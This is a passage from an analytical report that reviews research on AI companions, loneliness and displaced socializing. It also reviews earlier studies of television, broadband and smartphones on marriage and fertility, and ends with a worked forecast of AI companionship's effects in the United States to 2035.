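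Some products may do better than these averages suggest. De Freitas cites a six-week study in which university students given a companion designed to improve well-being became less lonely than students without it and felt more connected to their university. The companion may have encouraged students to take part in campus life, which a chatbot built only to be pleasant might not do.

### A year

The first studies to follow users for a year find more signs of harm, but they didn't assign anyone to use AI. Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times, four months apart, for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 2,149 people took part, and that 26% to 30% of those answering each survey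 had used a chatbot socially, such as for regular conversation or advice on life decisions.

People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more by the next, and people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months later. The second finding came from a single question about isolation. With a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not predict feeling more disconnected. The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make people lonelier.

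Measuring chatbot use before loneliness rules out some explanations but not all. A slowly worsening depression could lead someone to chat with an AI and then feel isolated four months later, without either causing the other. Folk and Dunn adjusted for events such as breakups and moves, but they can't adjust for everything that might affect both. Also, only 979 of the 2,149 people completed all four surveys. The study would understate any harm if the people who felt worst stopped answering, and overstate it if people who found new friends dropped out.

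The panel of Character.AI users run by Zhang and colleagues has the same weaknesses, but more severely. It lost 63% of its participants between the two surveys, mainly because they had left the website that recruited them. People who came back had used Character.AI less intensively at the start and reported lower well-being than those who didn't. The researchers adjusted the results for each person's estimated chance of returning, which is a standard correction. It works only as far as the available information explains why people left, so it can't account for, for example, a user who made friends at a new job and stopped doing paid surveys.

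Only the second survey asked about time with other people. Respondents chose one of six bands, from less than 10 minutes a day to more than 3 hours, and counted co-workers and classmates as well as friends. Someone who lost a job would report less contact even if they saw their friends as often as before. Heavier chatbot use at the first survey did not directly predict lower well-being a year later, once the researchers accounted for current use and earlier well-being. This could mean that people use chatbots more when their lives are going badly, or that only current use does harm.

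### Two weeks without AI

In their deactivation experiment, Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned ChatGPT users to stop using it for either 14 days or one day. This avoids the problem that people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. In mid-2026, the researchers screened 7,900 American ChatGPT users online. To qualify, people had to use ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, have had an account for at least a month, use the Chrome browser and accept the payment for quitting. Of the 1,250 who qualified, 625 took part. Both groups had to stop so that they would all experience quitting and be less likely to guess what the researchers expected.

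A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI assistants and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device, but it could miss someone who used a different assistant on a phone. Participants filled in longer surveys every few days. On most other days, they reported how many people they talked to and how long they spent socializing and working.

The table shows how the 14-day group's outcomes changed compared with the one-day group's. The last column gives the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if quitting had no effect.

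| Outcome | Difference in standard deviations | Chance if there were no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the experiment | −0.10 | 3% |
| Loneliness two weeks after it ended | −0.16 | 2% |
| Frequency of in-person interactions | +0.18 | 2% |
| Feeling of social support | +0.10 | 2% |
| Daily number of social interactions | +0.15 | 1% |
| Daily time spent socializing | +0.13 | 8% |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | 58% |

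The evidence that people who quit had more encounters is stronger than the evidence that they spent more time socializing. The gap in socializing time grew by about 0.024 standard deviations a day, so by the end of the two weeks it may have been about 0.3 standard deviations, more than twice the average gap. The researchers found no significant effect on mood or on broader well-being, such as life satisfaction.

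Participants' accounts suggest how this happened. Among those who stopped using AI for two weeks, 42% of answers described better social interactions and another 42% described little or no change. About 8% mentioned asking other people things they would otherwise have asked an AI, and around 9% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions.

Dropout may also have biased this result, because 86% of the 14-day group completed the final survey but only 74% of the one-day group did. For dropout to account for the whole effect of 0.10, the extra people who left the one-day group would have had to end up about 0.7 standard deviations less lonely than those who stayed, after adjusting for initial loneliness. That is a large difference, so dropout probably doesn't explain the whole effect, though a smaller difference could explain part of it. The results were similar when the researchers gave more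 weight to the kinds of people who tended to drop out.

Self-report is harder to deal with. Everyone knew whether they had given up AI for two weeks, and those who had may want to believe the effort did them good. At follow-up, they said they were still using AI less, but their ChatGPT records did not differ significantly from the other group's. They also still reported less loneliness, which could mean that they had kept up new social habits or that they were reporting what they thought the break should have done.

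Self-selection probably matters most for AI companionship, because the people most attached to an AI were unlikely to sign up. Only 3% of the conversations that participants shared concerned relationships or personal reflection, and a fifth of participants had never used AI socially. The experiment is therefore better evidence about ordinary use of an assistant than about AI companions.

### Short relief and longer displacement

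The short and long studies are compatible. Suppose a woman feels lonely one evening and talks to an AI for half an hour. She feels better, as people did in the 15-minute experiment, and doesn't call her sister. The next day she is about as lonely as before, as in the week-long experiment. After several months of such evenings, she and her sister may talk less often, and she may be lonelier than she would have been. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Elizabeth Dunn, a psychologist who worked on both the student trial and the year-long survey, compares chatbots to chips, which she considers fine for someone who is starving but a poor replacement for better food.

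Petrova (2026), in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, describes research reporting that AI companions improved users' mental health but damaged their offline relationships. Both effects were stronger when people used augmented reality, which places the companion in the user's surroundings on a screen. If this holds up, forecasters should not assume that better companions will displace less human contact.

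Much of the remaining disagreement comes from what each study compares AI use with. AI looks helpful compared with sitting alone, makes little difference compared with word games or journaling, and looks worse compared with texting a classmate. None of these studies measured what users would have done instead. De Freitas reports that in Common Sense Media's 2025 survey, a third of teenagers said they had chosen an AI companion over a real person for a serious conversation. That shows some replacement happens, but the figure counts a teenager who did this once the same as one who does it every day.

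### Isolated and well-connected users

AI may most help lonely people, because it supplies company they lack, or people with secure relationships, because they can use it to build on the social lives they already have. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) discusses the second possibility. Early internet use followed that pattern, with gains for extraverts and losses for introverts.

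Some evidence suggests that AI does the same. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower well-being. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, among people who socialized little at the start, those assigned personal topics socialized less at the end than those who could choose any topic. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI, argues that the same system strengthens whatever emotional state a user starts with, good or bad.

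If so, AI companions will deepen social inequality. Dunn and her colleagues found that people who practiced a difficult conversation with AI were more likely to go through with it. Confident people might use AI this way, while isolated people might have the conversation only with the AI.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users, 900 well-connected people each gain one minute of socializing a day, and 100 isolated people each lose 6 of the 10 minutes they had. Average socializing rises by 0.3 minutes a day, which hides the loss among the isolated people, so a forecast should also include the share of people who see almost nobody.

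The evidence for growing inequality is still thin. The Stanford result is a correlation, and 30 interviews can suggest a pattern but can't show how common it is. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) gives another reason for caution. It sorted 467 people who used AI socially into five groups, from those who treated it as a tool to those with an intimate bond. People with closer bonds felt more strongly that the AI met their need for connection, but the groups differed only slightly in loneliness. According to Dunn, nobody yet knows whether chatbots help or harm severely lonely people.

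### What the studies imply for the displacement ratio

Most of these studies can't be used to calculate a displacement ratio because they recorded feelings or questionnaire scores, not minutes. Only the Character.AI panel and the deactivation experiment come close to allowing it, and both require assumptions.

| Design | Studies | Displacement ratio for human contact |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to a week | De Freitas and colleagues | None, because they did not measure contact |
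| Two to four weeks of assigned use | Li; Guingrich and Graziano; Kirk and colleagues; Fang and colleagues | None, because they measured scores, and people used the AI for only minutes a day |
| One-year surveys | Folk and Dunn | None, because they measured feelings and how often people used chatbots |
| One-year panel of Character.AI users | Zhang and colleagues | 0.2 to 0.3, probably too high |
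| Two weeks without AI assistants | Zhao and colleagues | 0.2 to 0.4, with sampling error from about 0 to 0.7 |

In the Character.AI panel, people whose chatbot use was one standard deviation higher reported in-person time that was 0.17 standard deviations lower. If chatbot time and in-person time vary equally from person to person, each extra minute with a chatbot is associated with 0.17 fewer minutes with people. If in-person time varies twice as much, the ratio is 0.34. But the scale for chatbot use also included questions about attachment and habit, and the association includes people who turned to chatbots because they were already alone. The ratio is therefore more useful as an upper limit on how much in-person time chatbots displace.

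In the deactivation experiment, socializing time rose by 0.13 standard deviations. The standard deviation of socializing time in American time diaries is roughly 85 minutes a day, which would make the increase about 11 minutes a day. The 90% confidence interval is about 1 to 21 minutes. If participants gave up 30 to 60 minutes of AI use a day, they gained 0.2 to 0.4 minutes of socializing for each of those minutes.

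National figures suggest that the estimate of 11 minutes less socializing a day is too high. About a quarter of American adults open a chatbot every day. If a fifth of adults used AI as much as the participants did and each lost 11 minutes, AI alone would have cut average socializing by 2.2 minutes a day. At its long-run rate of decline, socializing would have fallen by only about 1.3 minutes a day over the three years after ChatGPT's release. The newest diaries show no clear break from that trend.

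For AI companionship, these results support keeping 0.1 as the central estimate but raising the top of the range from 0.3 to 0.4. The deactivation experiment points to a higher ratio, but much of its effect may come from practical questions that people would otherwise have asked each other. That contact would be lost even if nobody used AI for company, so a forecaster should estimate it separately.

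To measure the ratio of socializing time lost to time spent with AI companions, a trial would need much heavier use. The trials asked for 5 to 15 minutes a day, while people in the sample studied by Sahandi and Banks averaged about 5.5 hours a week with their AI companion, or 47 minutes a day. At a ratio of 0.1, 10 minutes of AI a day would reduce socializing by one minute. With a single time diary from each person, researchers would need nearly 80,000 participants for a margin of error of one minute. With an hour of AI a day, the expected loss is 6 minutes, and a 6-minute margin of error would require about 2,200 participants. Collecting several diaries from each person would reduce the number further.

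Researchers could also measure contact with audio recorders instead of relying on people's memories. *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes work by Valeria Pfeifer, who analyzed short audio samples from more than 2,000 people and estimated that the number of words people spoke per day fell by 338 each year between 2005 and 2019. The same method in a trial of AI companions could show whether people talk less to others, provided it separated speech to a person from speech to a machine. It could also cover the friends and partners of AI users, because none of these studies measured the time they lost with those users.

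## Marriage and births: television, broadband, smartphones and AI partners

If people spend less time together, fewer may marry and have children, but time diaries can't measure that effect. Media can change births by changing what people want, for instance when a popular show makes small families look normal. They can also take up time that people would have spent meeting, dating or having sex, or provide information and introductions, such as advice on contraception or a dating site. These effects can work in opposite directions. A phone that keeps a 17-year-old at home on Friday nights makes a pregnancy less likely, but a dating app may help her find a husband at 28.

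### Television and the size of families

The best-known evidence on content comes from Brazil, where the Globo television network spread gradually from 1965 and built its evening schedule around soap operas. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) reports that 72% of the leading female characters under 50 had no children and another 21% had only one. Brazilian women had about six when Globo began. The paper compares places that Globo's signal reached earlier and later. The signal's arrival lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by about half a percentage point, or 5%, roughly the effect of 1.6 more years of schooling. The effect was strongest among poorer women. Parents in areas with the signal were also more likely to name their babies after soap opera characters, so the stories probably mattered, not only the hours spent watching.

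Evidence from American television is weaker. MTV's reality series *16 and Pregnant*, which began in June 2009, followed teenagers through pregnancy and early motherhood. *Media Influences on Social Outcomes* (Kearney and Levine, 2015) compared areas with high and low MTV viewing before the series. It estimated that the series cut teenage births by 4.3% in the 18 months after it began, about a quarter of the total fall in that period.

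Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner dispute this in *A Cautionary Tale of Evaluating Identifying Assumptions*. They found teenage birth rates in the two kinds of area were already following different trends before the series began, so the later gap may have had another cause. Kearney and Levine defended their estimate in a published reply. The main study of smartphones and births faces the same objection about earlier trends.

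AI-made shows could influence how many children people want, but the direction is hard to predict. Globo showed the same small families to most of Brazil at once. If every viewer gets a different story, the effects on family size could cancel out, unless the stories share a bias. AI also affects what people read about parenthood. Adserà (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and fertility*, notes that personalized feeds give people advice on the "right" age to have children and on the costs of raising them, and that researchers don't yet know how this changes their plans.

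### Why home internet raised some births and lowered others

Studies of home internet have found effects on marriage and births in both directions. Bellou (2015), in *The Impact of Internet Diffusion on Marriage Rates*, found that marriage rates among Americans aged 21 to 30 rose where broadband spread faster. Guldi and Herbst (2017), in *Offline Effects of Online Connecting*, attribute at least 7% of the fall in American teenage births between 1999 and 2007 to broadband. Billari, Giuntella and Stella (2019), in *Does Broadband Internet Affect Fertility?*, used quirks of Germany's old telephone network to compare similar households with and without fast connections. They report that broadband raised births among highly educated women aged 25 and over and had no clear effect on births among less educated women.

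These results are compatible because the groups had different reasons for having or not having children. Most teenage pregnancies are unintended, so better information about contraception and more evenings at home both reduce them. Many of the German women wanted children but struggled to combine them with a career. Broadband let more of them work from home or part-time, and they spent more time with their children. The Americans in their twenties were looking for partners, and the internet of the early 2000s, which people did not yet carry with them all day, helped them search.

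Later evidence suggests the opposite effect on marriage. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo studied women born from 1985 to 1995 in 3,129 American counties. Rugged counties got fast 4G mobile internet later because hills make mobile towers more expensive, so they used terrain to predict how much coverage each woman's county had when she was 18 to 25. They estimate that full coverage during those years lowered the share of women who had ever married by 34 percentage points.

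That estimate is implausibly large. The married share of all Americans aged 25 to 44 fell by only 10 points between 2003 and 2024, although that group includes people who were past 25 when 4G arrived. Rugged counties also differ from flat ones in ways that affect marriage, such as their jobs and their exposure to opioids. When the economists dropped Appalachia and the counties with the most opioid prescriptions, the estimate fell to about 28 points. The estimate may have the right sign, but its size is too unreliable to use in a forecast.

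The same terrain method produces very large estimates for teenage births. Ten extra percentage points of broadband are associated with a fall about 19 points larger between 2003 and 2018. At that rate, a 40-point rise in broadband would halve teenage births, which would leave little for other causes to explain.

For older women, Hudson and Moscoso Boedo had public birth data for only 522 mostly urban counties. Terrain did not predict coverage in those counties, so they compared birth rates directly. Every ten points of broadband at ages 18 to 25 was associated with 1.1% fewer births among women aged 20 to 24 and 0.65% fewer among those aged 25 to 29. But broadband at ages 25 to 32 was associated with 1.5% more births among women aged 25 to 29. This could be the German effect, or it could reflect wealthy cities where women have children later.

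Better matching doesn't necessarily lead to more marriages either. According to research that Hudson and Moscoso Boedo review, the share of new American heterosexual couples who met online rose from 3.9% in the mid-1990s to 39% in 2017. Marriage fell over the same period. They also describe a study of Tinder's spread through college fraternities and sororities, which found that the app led to much more casual sex but had no effect on long-term partnerships.

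### The iPhone on AT&T's network

From June 2007 to February 2011, Apple sold the iPhone in the United States only through the carrier AT&T, and the phone was of little use in places without AT&T's mobile broadband. Myers and Hooper (2026), in *Is the iPhone Birth Control?*, used these differences in coverage to estimate the phone's effect on births. They compared 914 counties where AT&T covered more than 90% of the population with 1,399 where it covered less than 10%, and left out the 794 in between. Because pregnancy takes nine months, they treated 2008 as the first year in which the iPhone could affect births.

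Between 2007 and 2011, teenage births fell by 26.0% in the covered counties and 13.8% in the uncovered ones. Comparing these declines directly is misleading because the two groups were very different. In the average covered county, 66% of people lived in urban areas and the median household income was about $74,000, compared with 28% and about $56,000 in the average uncovered county.

Myers and Hooper adjusted for this in two ways. First, they gave more weight to uncovered counties that resembled the covered ones in their urban, Black and Hispanic population shares and their Republican vote. Second, they weighted the uncovered counties so that their combined birth trend before 2008 ran parallel to that of the covered counties.

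The table shows both sets of estimates, averaged over 2008 to 2011. The last column applies the past-births method to a comparison that should show no effect, because Verizon had a large network in 2008 and 2009 but sold no iPhones in those years and no Android phones until November 2009.

| Women's age | iPhone effect, matched on county traits | iPhone effect, matched on past births | "Effect" of Verizon coverage, 2008–2009 |
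|---|---|---|---|
| 15–19 | −4.5% | −8.0% | +0.6% |
| 20–24 | −3.2% | −6.6% | −0.4% |
| 25–29 | −1.0% | −1.3% | −3 to −5% |
| 30–34 | −2.7% | −3.6% | −3 to −5% |
| 35–39 | −1.4% | −1.3% | −3 to −5% |
| 40–44 | −6.4% | −2.5% | −3.5% |

Chance could explain the county-traits estimates at 25 to 29 and over 35, and the Verizon figures for women under 25 and over 40.

To estimate the national effect, Myers and Hooper scaled the county estimates by each county's coverage and calculated how many babies would have been born without the iPhone. Births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 19 fell from 41.5 in 2007 to 31.2 in 2011. By the past-births method, they would have fallen only to 34.4 without the iPhone, so the phone accounts for 3.2 of the 10.3 fewer births per 1,000, or 31%. By the county-traits method, it accounts for 21%. The general fertility rate, which covers all women aged 15 to 44, fell by 6.2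 births per 1,000, and the iPhone accounts for 2.1 to 3.2 of them, or 33 to 52%.

The overall share is larger than the share for teenagers because of women over 30. Their birth rate hardly changed between 2007 and 2011, but by this calculation it would have risen by about 4% without the iPhone, and those missing births count toward the total. They are also the least reliable part of the result, because Verizon coverage alone appeared to reduce births at ages 30 to 39 by as much as the iPhone did. Women aged 30 to 44 are about half of all women of childbearing age, and leaving out the effect on them lowers the iPhone's share of the fall to roughly 23 to 37%.

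### Objections to the iPhone estimate

The demographer Dowd argues in *Did the iPhone Cause the Baby Bust?* that the study isn't a natural experiment, because AT&T built its network where it expected to make money. The covered counties were richer and more urban, and the 2007–2009 recession hit housing in urban areas especially hard. If births fell more in those counties because of the recession, the extra fall would look like an effect of the iPhone. Matching doesn't solve this, since two counties can follow the same trend until 2007 and respond differently to a crash in 2008.

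Few of the uncovered counties closely resemble the covered ones, either. To make the two groups similar, Myers and Hooper had to weight a few counties so heavily that the comparison group was equivalent to only 77 counties. The period for matching past births was short, and national birth rates were fairly flat during it, so many counties could look like good matches by chance.

Dowd also doubts that the early iPhone could have had such a large effect. The first model cost $499 plus at least $59.99 a month. The app store didn't open until July 2008, and Instagram didn't launch until October 2010. In May 2011, only 12 to 13% of Americans aged 20 to 24 owned an iPhone.

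Myers and Hooper estimated how much the iPhone would have had to reduce births among its owners and their partners to produce the overall declines they found. In covered counties, about 14% of women and 15% of men aged 20 to 24 owned an iPhone in 2011. If couples form at random, at least one partner owned an iPhone in 27% of couples. To lower the whole group's birth rate by 3.7 to 10.1%, as their 2011 estimates suggest, the phone would have had to cut births among those couples by 14 to 37%. For teenagers, the required cut is 40 to 56%. The true figures would have to be higher, because many babies born in 2011 were conceived in 2010, when fewer people had iPhones. Myers and Hooper point out that phones can also affect people who don't own one. If half a group of friends stops organizing parties, the others meet fewer people too.

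The effects on women under 25 remained after Myers and Hooper adjusted for local unemployment, poverty, income and house prices, and for anything that affected a whole state in a given year. The effects also remained when they ended the analysis in 2009, before Android phones could have reached the uncovered counties. *My take on that iPhone fertility paper* (2026), a post on an economics blog, concludes that these tests deal with some of the more obvious criticisms. But Dowd finds an effect in the first two years suspicious because so few people had an iPhone then.

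In another test, the economists pretended that the iPhone had arrived in an earlier year. When they matched on past births, the false dates produced little effect among women under 25. When they matched on county traits, the largest false effect exceeded the real first-year effect in five of six age groups, which is a good reason to distrust that method, even though its estimates are smaller.

The tests on other carriers are the most informative because they show whether good mobile coverage without a smartphone had the same effect. In ProMarket's *America's Most Effective Birth Control Wasn't a Policy. It Was a Phone* (2026), one of the economists writes, "Connectivity alone did nothing." The evidence in the paper's appendix is less clear. Sprint coverage was associated with 3.1% fewer births at ages 20 to 24 in 2008 and 2009, before Sprint's Android phones could have affected births. That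 is nearly half the iPhone estimate for the same age group. The results for 2011, after Android phones reached these networks, support the economists' conclusion better. Births in Sprint's counties were then about 8% lower at ages 15 to 24. In Verizon's counties they were 3% lower at ages 15 to 19, which could be chance, and no lower at ages 20 to 24.

Dowd proposes checking whether AT&T coverage also predicts things the iPhone shouldn't affect, such as foreclosures. If it does, the recession is the likelier explanation. In a comment on her article, the researchers replied that they were revising the paper to adjust for population density in each year, cover a longer period before 2008 and estimate effects for urban areas separately, and that the new results were reassuring. Michigan Public's *Can smartphones help explain the drop in birth rates?* (2026) also reports that the effect remains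 after adjusting for density and local economic conditions. Until the revision is out, it is reasonable to accept an effect of around 4% on births to women under 25 and set aside the estimates for older women.

Even if the effect is real, it's not clear how it happened. Among teenagers, better information or more caution looks more important than lost time together. Americans aged 15 to 19 spent 141 minutes a day with friends in 2003 and 43 in 2024, but the share of women that age who had had sex in the past month barely changed between 2002 and 2017–2019, at about a quarter. The share who used contraception the last time they had sex rose from 84% to 94%. Lost time is a better fit for women aged 25 to 29. The share of them who had had sex in the past month fell from 75% to 61%. Using time diaries, Myers and Hooper estimated that AT&T coverage reduced time with friends by about 20% at ages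 15 to 19, but the sample was so small that the result could easily be chance.

### Relationships as a stock of time

Hudson and Moscoso Boedo have a model of how lost time could lower births. Each person has a stock of relationship depth, D, which grows with the time they spend on close relationships, h, and wears away when they neglect them:

D_t = (1 − δ) D_(t−1) + h_t

The subscript t is the year, and δ is the fraction of the stock that disappears each year. The economists set δ at 0.15, based partly on research that tracked how quickly people feel less close to friends they don't see. The chance of having a child in a year, b, rises with the stock, but by less and less:

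b(D) = 1 − e^(−D/κ)

In the model, κ, which controls how quickly the gains shrink, is 10. The model's people divide their time between relationships and everything else, such as television and phones. As phones get cheaper relative to wages, other leisure becomes more rewarding, so people put less time into relationships.

Suppose someone has a stock of 4, which loses 15% a year, and they keep it steady by adding 0.6 a year through time spent on relationships. Their yearly chance of a birth is 33%. If they cut that time by a tenth, to 0.54, the stock falls slowly toward 3.6 and the chance of a birth falls by about 8%, toward 30%. Only a little over half of that fall happens in the first five years. A technology that takes people's time today can therefore keep lowering births for a decade, even if its use doesn't increase.

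The economists set five of the model's parameters to match American time use and the number of children per adult aged 25 to 44, which fell from 1.305 in 2007 to 1.064 in 2024. When they reran the model with phone prices frozen at their 2007 level, children per adult fell only to 1.167. In the model, then, the continued fall in prices accounts for 43% of the decline.

The model attributes the whole fall in births to cheaper phones. The 57% of the decline outside the 43% also comes from phones getting cheaper, but before 2007, when few people had a phone that did much beyond calls and texts. Housing costs, contraception and women's wages play no part in the modeled change.

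The close fit is also weak evidence, because the economists used five adjustable numbers to match six figures. Timing is a better test, and the model does worse on it. For the rich countries of the OECD together, it predicts a 17.3% fall in the total fertility rate between 2007 and 2019, but the actual fall was 10.8%. The actual fall catches up with the prediction by 2023. The model also predicts much the same fall in every country, while the actual changes between 2007 and 2023 ranged from −43% in South Korea to +17% in Hungary and Slovakia. Assuming the typical decline in every country would have worked about as well.

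Hudson and Moscoso Boedo use a similar model for Japan and get quite different results. In their model, better digital leisure appeals more to single people than to couples, because couples have to compromise over how they spend their time. The model explains 21% of the fall in marriage and 73% of the fall in births.

Their earlier study of teenage births also fits poorly with the new model. Reason (2026) quotes its conclusion: "Whatever the smartphone shock is doing to fertility, it is doing to teens." The study found no break in births among women aged 25 and over in the typical country. The two can be reconciled if relationships wear away slowly, since older women could then respond later, but the new model would then depend on a delayed effect that the economists haven't yet measured well.

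The economists' most important assumption for AI, which they didn't test, is that only time spent in person adds to the stock. Under this assumption, an AI companion would lower births by taking up time, but could never raise them by helping a couple get along.

### What couples report about AI partners

Direct evidence on AI and relationships comes from surveys. *Secret Soulmates*, a survey report by Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues (2026), found that about 15% of young American adults in serious relationships regularly chat with an AI that simulates a romantic partner, and another 20 to 30% had tried one. About 13% often engaged in romantic or sexual role-play with an AI. Among regular users, 30% said their partner knew nothing about their use.

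About 68% of regular users said it was easier to talk about their feelings with the AI than with real people. Half wished their human partner would behave more like the AI, and 56% wished their conversations with their partner were more like those with the AI. If AI partners change what people expect from a husband or wife, they could affect marriage even when they take up little time, much as Brazilian soap operas affected family size by changing what people wanted.

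The Institute for Family Studies reports that people who regularly used an AI partner were 46% less likely to be in a stable relationship and 40% less likely to have high-quality communication with their human partner. They were also more satisfied with the relationship. The institute suggests that the AI soothes frustrations while weakening the bond, but did not test this.

The 46% is probably a reduction in the odds that a relationship is stable, because researchers usually analyze yes-or-no outcomes with a model that gives changes in odds. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. If 60% of couples without an AI partner are stable, their odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Odds 46% lower are 0.81, which means that 45% of the AI users' relationships are stable. If the 46% applied to the share itself, only 32% would be.

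A bigger problem, as Willoughby and colleagues acknowledge, is that the survey questioned people only once, so it can't show whether AI use makes relationships unstable or unstable relationships lead to AI use. A man whose girlfriend is about to leave may start talking to an AI, and the survey would then record a user in an unstable relationship. Careless answers could also produce the odd mix of results, because someone who agrees with every statement would appear to use an AI partner, to be satisfied, and perhaps to be thinking of breaking up.

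The sample also includes only people who already had a partner, so it can't show whether AI partners keep single people from looking for a human partner, or how many couples had already split up. Single people matter most for a forecast of marriage, and most of the American fall in children per adult came from fewer marriages. A better study would recruit single people in their early twenties, record their AI use, and follow them for five years to see who finds a partner. Even then, researchers would need something like random assignment to separate the effect of the AI from the reasons people turn to it.

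Both organizations behind the survey promote marriage, and their report calls AI romance "counterfeit" love, so it would help if other pollsters asked the same questions, though the figures shouldn't be dismissed. Gallup found 10% for a similar age group, which suggests that the 15% is somewhat high or based on a looser definition.

### How AI could help people form families

AI might also lead to more marriages and births. It could help shy people practice conversation, as the chatbot Noora did for adults with autism in a trial, and people who rehearse a hard conversation with AI are more likely to go through with it. Couples could also use it to rehearse difficult conversations about money or children. No study has yet followed such users to see whether more of them find partners or stay together.

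AI could also improve matchmaking. Adserà cites research from Germany in which highly educated women were less likely to marry when they met partners offline but more likely when they met them online, partly because they could find men who shared their views on marriage and gender roles. Couples who meet online also tend to divide housework more equally, which may make women more willing to have children. But dating apps tend to pair people with similar education. If AI makes this matching more effective, graduates may find partners more easily while people with less education and unstable jobs find it harder. Better matchmaking also may not lead to more couples, since the Tinder result shows that an app can be very good at arranging dates without doing so.

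Help at home may matter more for births. In a survey that Adserà describes, 65 AI experts in Japan and Britain estimated that within ten years machines could take over 39% of the time people spend on domestic tasks. The estimate was 44% for housework and 28% for care. At 39%, a parent who spends three hours a day on such work would save about 70 minutes. The experts were estimating what machines could do, and families may not buy them or trust them with a baby. People may also use the saved time for something other than having more children. Household appliances greatly cut women's housework in the 20th century, and many women used the time for paid work.

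AI may improve fertility treatment too, for example by choosing which embryos to transfer. If 3% of babies are born through such treatment and AI raises its success rate by a fifth, births would rise by 0.6%, or by more if better results led more couples to try it. Adserà expects wealthier couples to benefit most, unless public health systems pay for the treatment.

AI might also leave people with less time for a family, because monitoring software and higher output can lengthen the working day. A couple who have both lost their jobs to AI may have time for a child but not feel able to afford one. As with hours of work, these effects don't belong in the estimate for companionship.

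### How far the smartphone estimates apply to AI partners

The strongest smartphone evidence concerns teenagers, whose birth rate is already low. The rate at ages 15 to 19 fell by 70% between 2007 and 2024, to about 12 births per 1,000 women. An 8% reduction meant about three fewer births per 1,000 in 2007, but would mean only about one fewer now. To reduce total births much, AI partners would have to lower them mostly among women over 25, for whom the smartphone evidence is least reliable.

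Phones change how whole groups of friends spend their evenings, while an AI partner mainly affects its user and the people who might have dated that user. But early iPhones offered little that resembled a relationship, so each AI partner could have a larger effect on its user's love life. The iPhone's effect also worked partly through contraception, and there is no obvious reason for AI partners to influence contraception in the same way.

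Two rough calculations can still give a forecaster a starting point. Myers and Hooper's estimates imply that, among couples aged 25 to 39, iPhone ownership by at least one partner lowered births by 5 to 14%. If 5% of young men and 5% of young women used an AI partner daily, about 10% of randomly matched couples would include at least one user. If AI partners had the same effect as iPhones, births would fall by 0.5 to 1.4%. If 15% used one, 28% of couples would include a user, and births would fall by up to 4%.

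The other calculation uses the relationship model, in which each 1% fall in the stock from its modeled 2024 average of 3.18 lowers births by about 0.85%. In the invented town, a displacement ratio of 0.1 reduced in-person socializing by 2%. If time on close relationships fell by the same percentage, births would eventually fall by about 1.7%. This estimate is probably too high, because much of the lost time would have been spent with friends and relatives, who contribute less to births than a partner does.

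On this evidence, a central estimate is that AI companionship will reduce births in 2035 by about 1%, with a range from a 1% rise to a 4% fall. The rise allows for better matchmaking, coaching and fertility treatment. The estimate is a judgment, and the two calculations agree partly because both rest on weak numbers. If about 70% of the effect comes through fewer marriages, as in the recent American decline, a 1% fall in births would go with about 0.7% fewer married adults. Since 54% of Americans aged 25 to 44 are married, the married share of that group would fall by about 0.4 percentage points.

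Most babies born in 2035 will have parents who met several years earlier, and relationship depth takes about four years to fall by half. A forecast of births in 2035 should therefore start from the number of people using AI partners around 2030, which will be well below the 2035 number if use is still growing.

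## Putting the estimates together: a worked forecast to 2035

A forecast for the United States in 2035 should count only the growth in AI companionship after 2026 as an effect. It should also label each input as measured (from counts of Americans), borrowed (from studies of an earlier technology), or assumed (the forecaster's judgment).

| Input | Central case | High case | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
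| In-person socializing in 2024, ages 15 and over | 31.8 minutes a day | 31.8 | Measured |
| The same in 2035 if the old trend continues | 27.2 minutes a day | 27.2 | Measured trend, assumed to last |
| Rise in the share of adults using AI for company daily | 15 points | 24 points | Assumed, from a poll and expert opinion |
| Minutes a day per user | 45 | 120 | Assumed |
| Displacement ratio | 0.1 | 0.5 | Borrowed from television and the internet |
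| Fall in young men's hours per dose of better leisure | 1% | 2.2% | Borrowed from games and computers |
| Fall in births among couples with a user | 7% | 14% | Borrowed from the iPhone |

Every input about AI's effect is borrowed or assumed. The estimated rise in users starts from the AP-NORC poll, which found that 6% of adults used AI for companionship daily in mid-2025. On the adoption curve with a 33% ceiling, the share grows from about 7% in mid-2026 to 23% in mid-2035, a rise of 16 points. If the true share in 2025 was only 3%, the same curve gives a rise of about 14 points. The high case uses the rise the expert panel expects by 2040, which the curve with a 72% ceiling nearly reaches by 2035.

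The 45-minute figure is 30 minutes a day at today's quality plus 15 minutes for better products. It is close to the 47 minutes that Sahandi and Banks found among people who use AI socially. The 120-minute figure is more than Character.AI's most active users spent in 2024.

### Socializing

In the central case, the loss per adult is 0.15 × 45 × 0.1, or about 0.7 minutes a day.

| Case | Rise in users | Minutes per user | Ratio | Minutes lost per adult | Share of 31.8 minutes |
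|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 15 points | 45 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2% |
| Fewer users, more displacement | 9 points | 45 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 4% |
| High | 24 points | 120 | 0.5 | 14.4 | 45% |

In the middle row, adoption rises more slowly, by the 9 points that the panel expects by the end of 2030. The loss is still nearly twice the central estimate because each minute with an AI displaces three times as much socializing.

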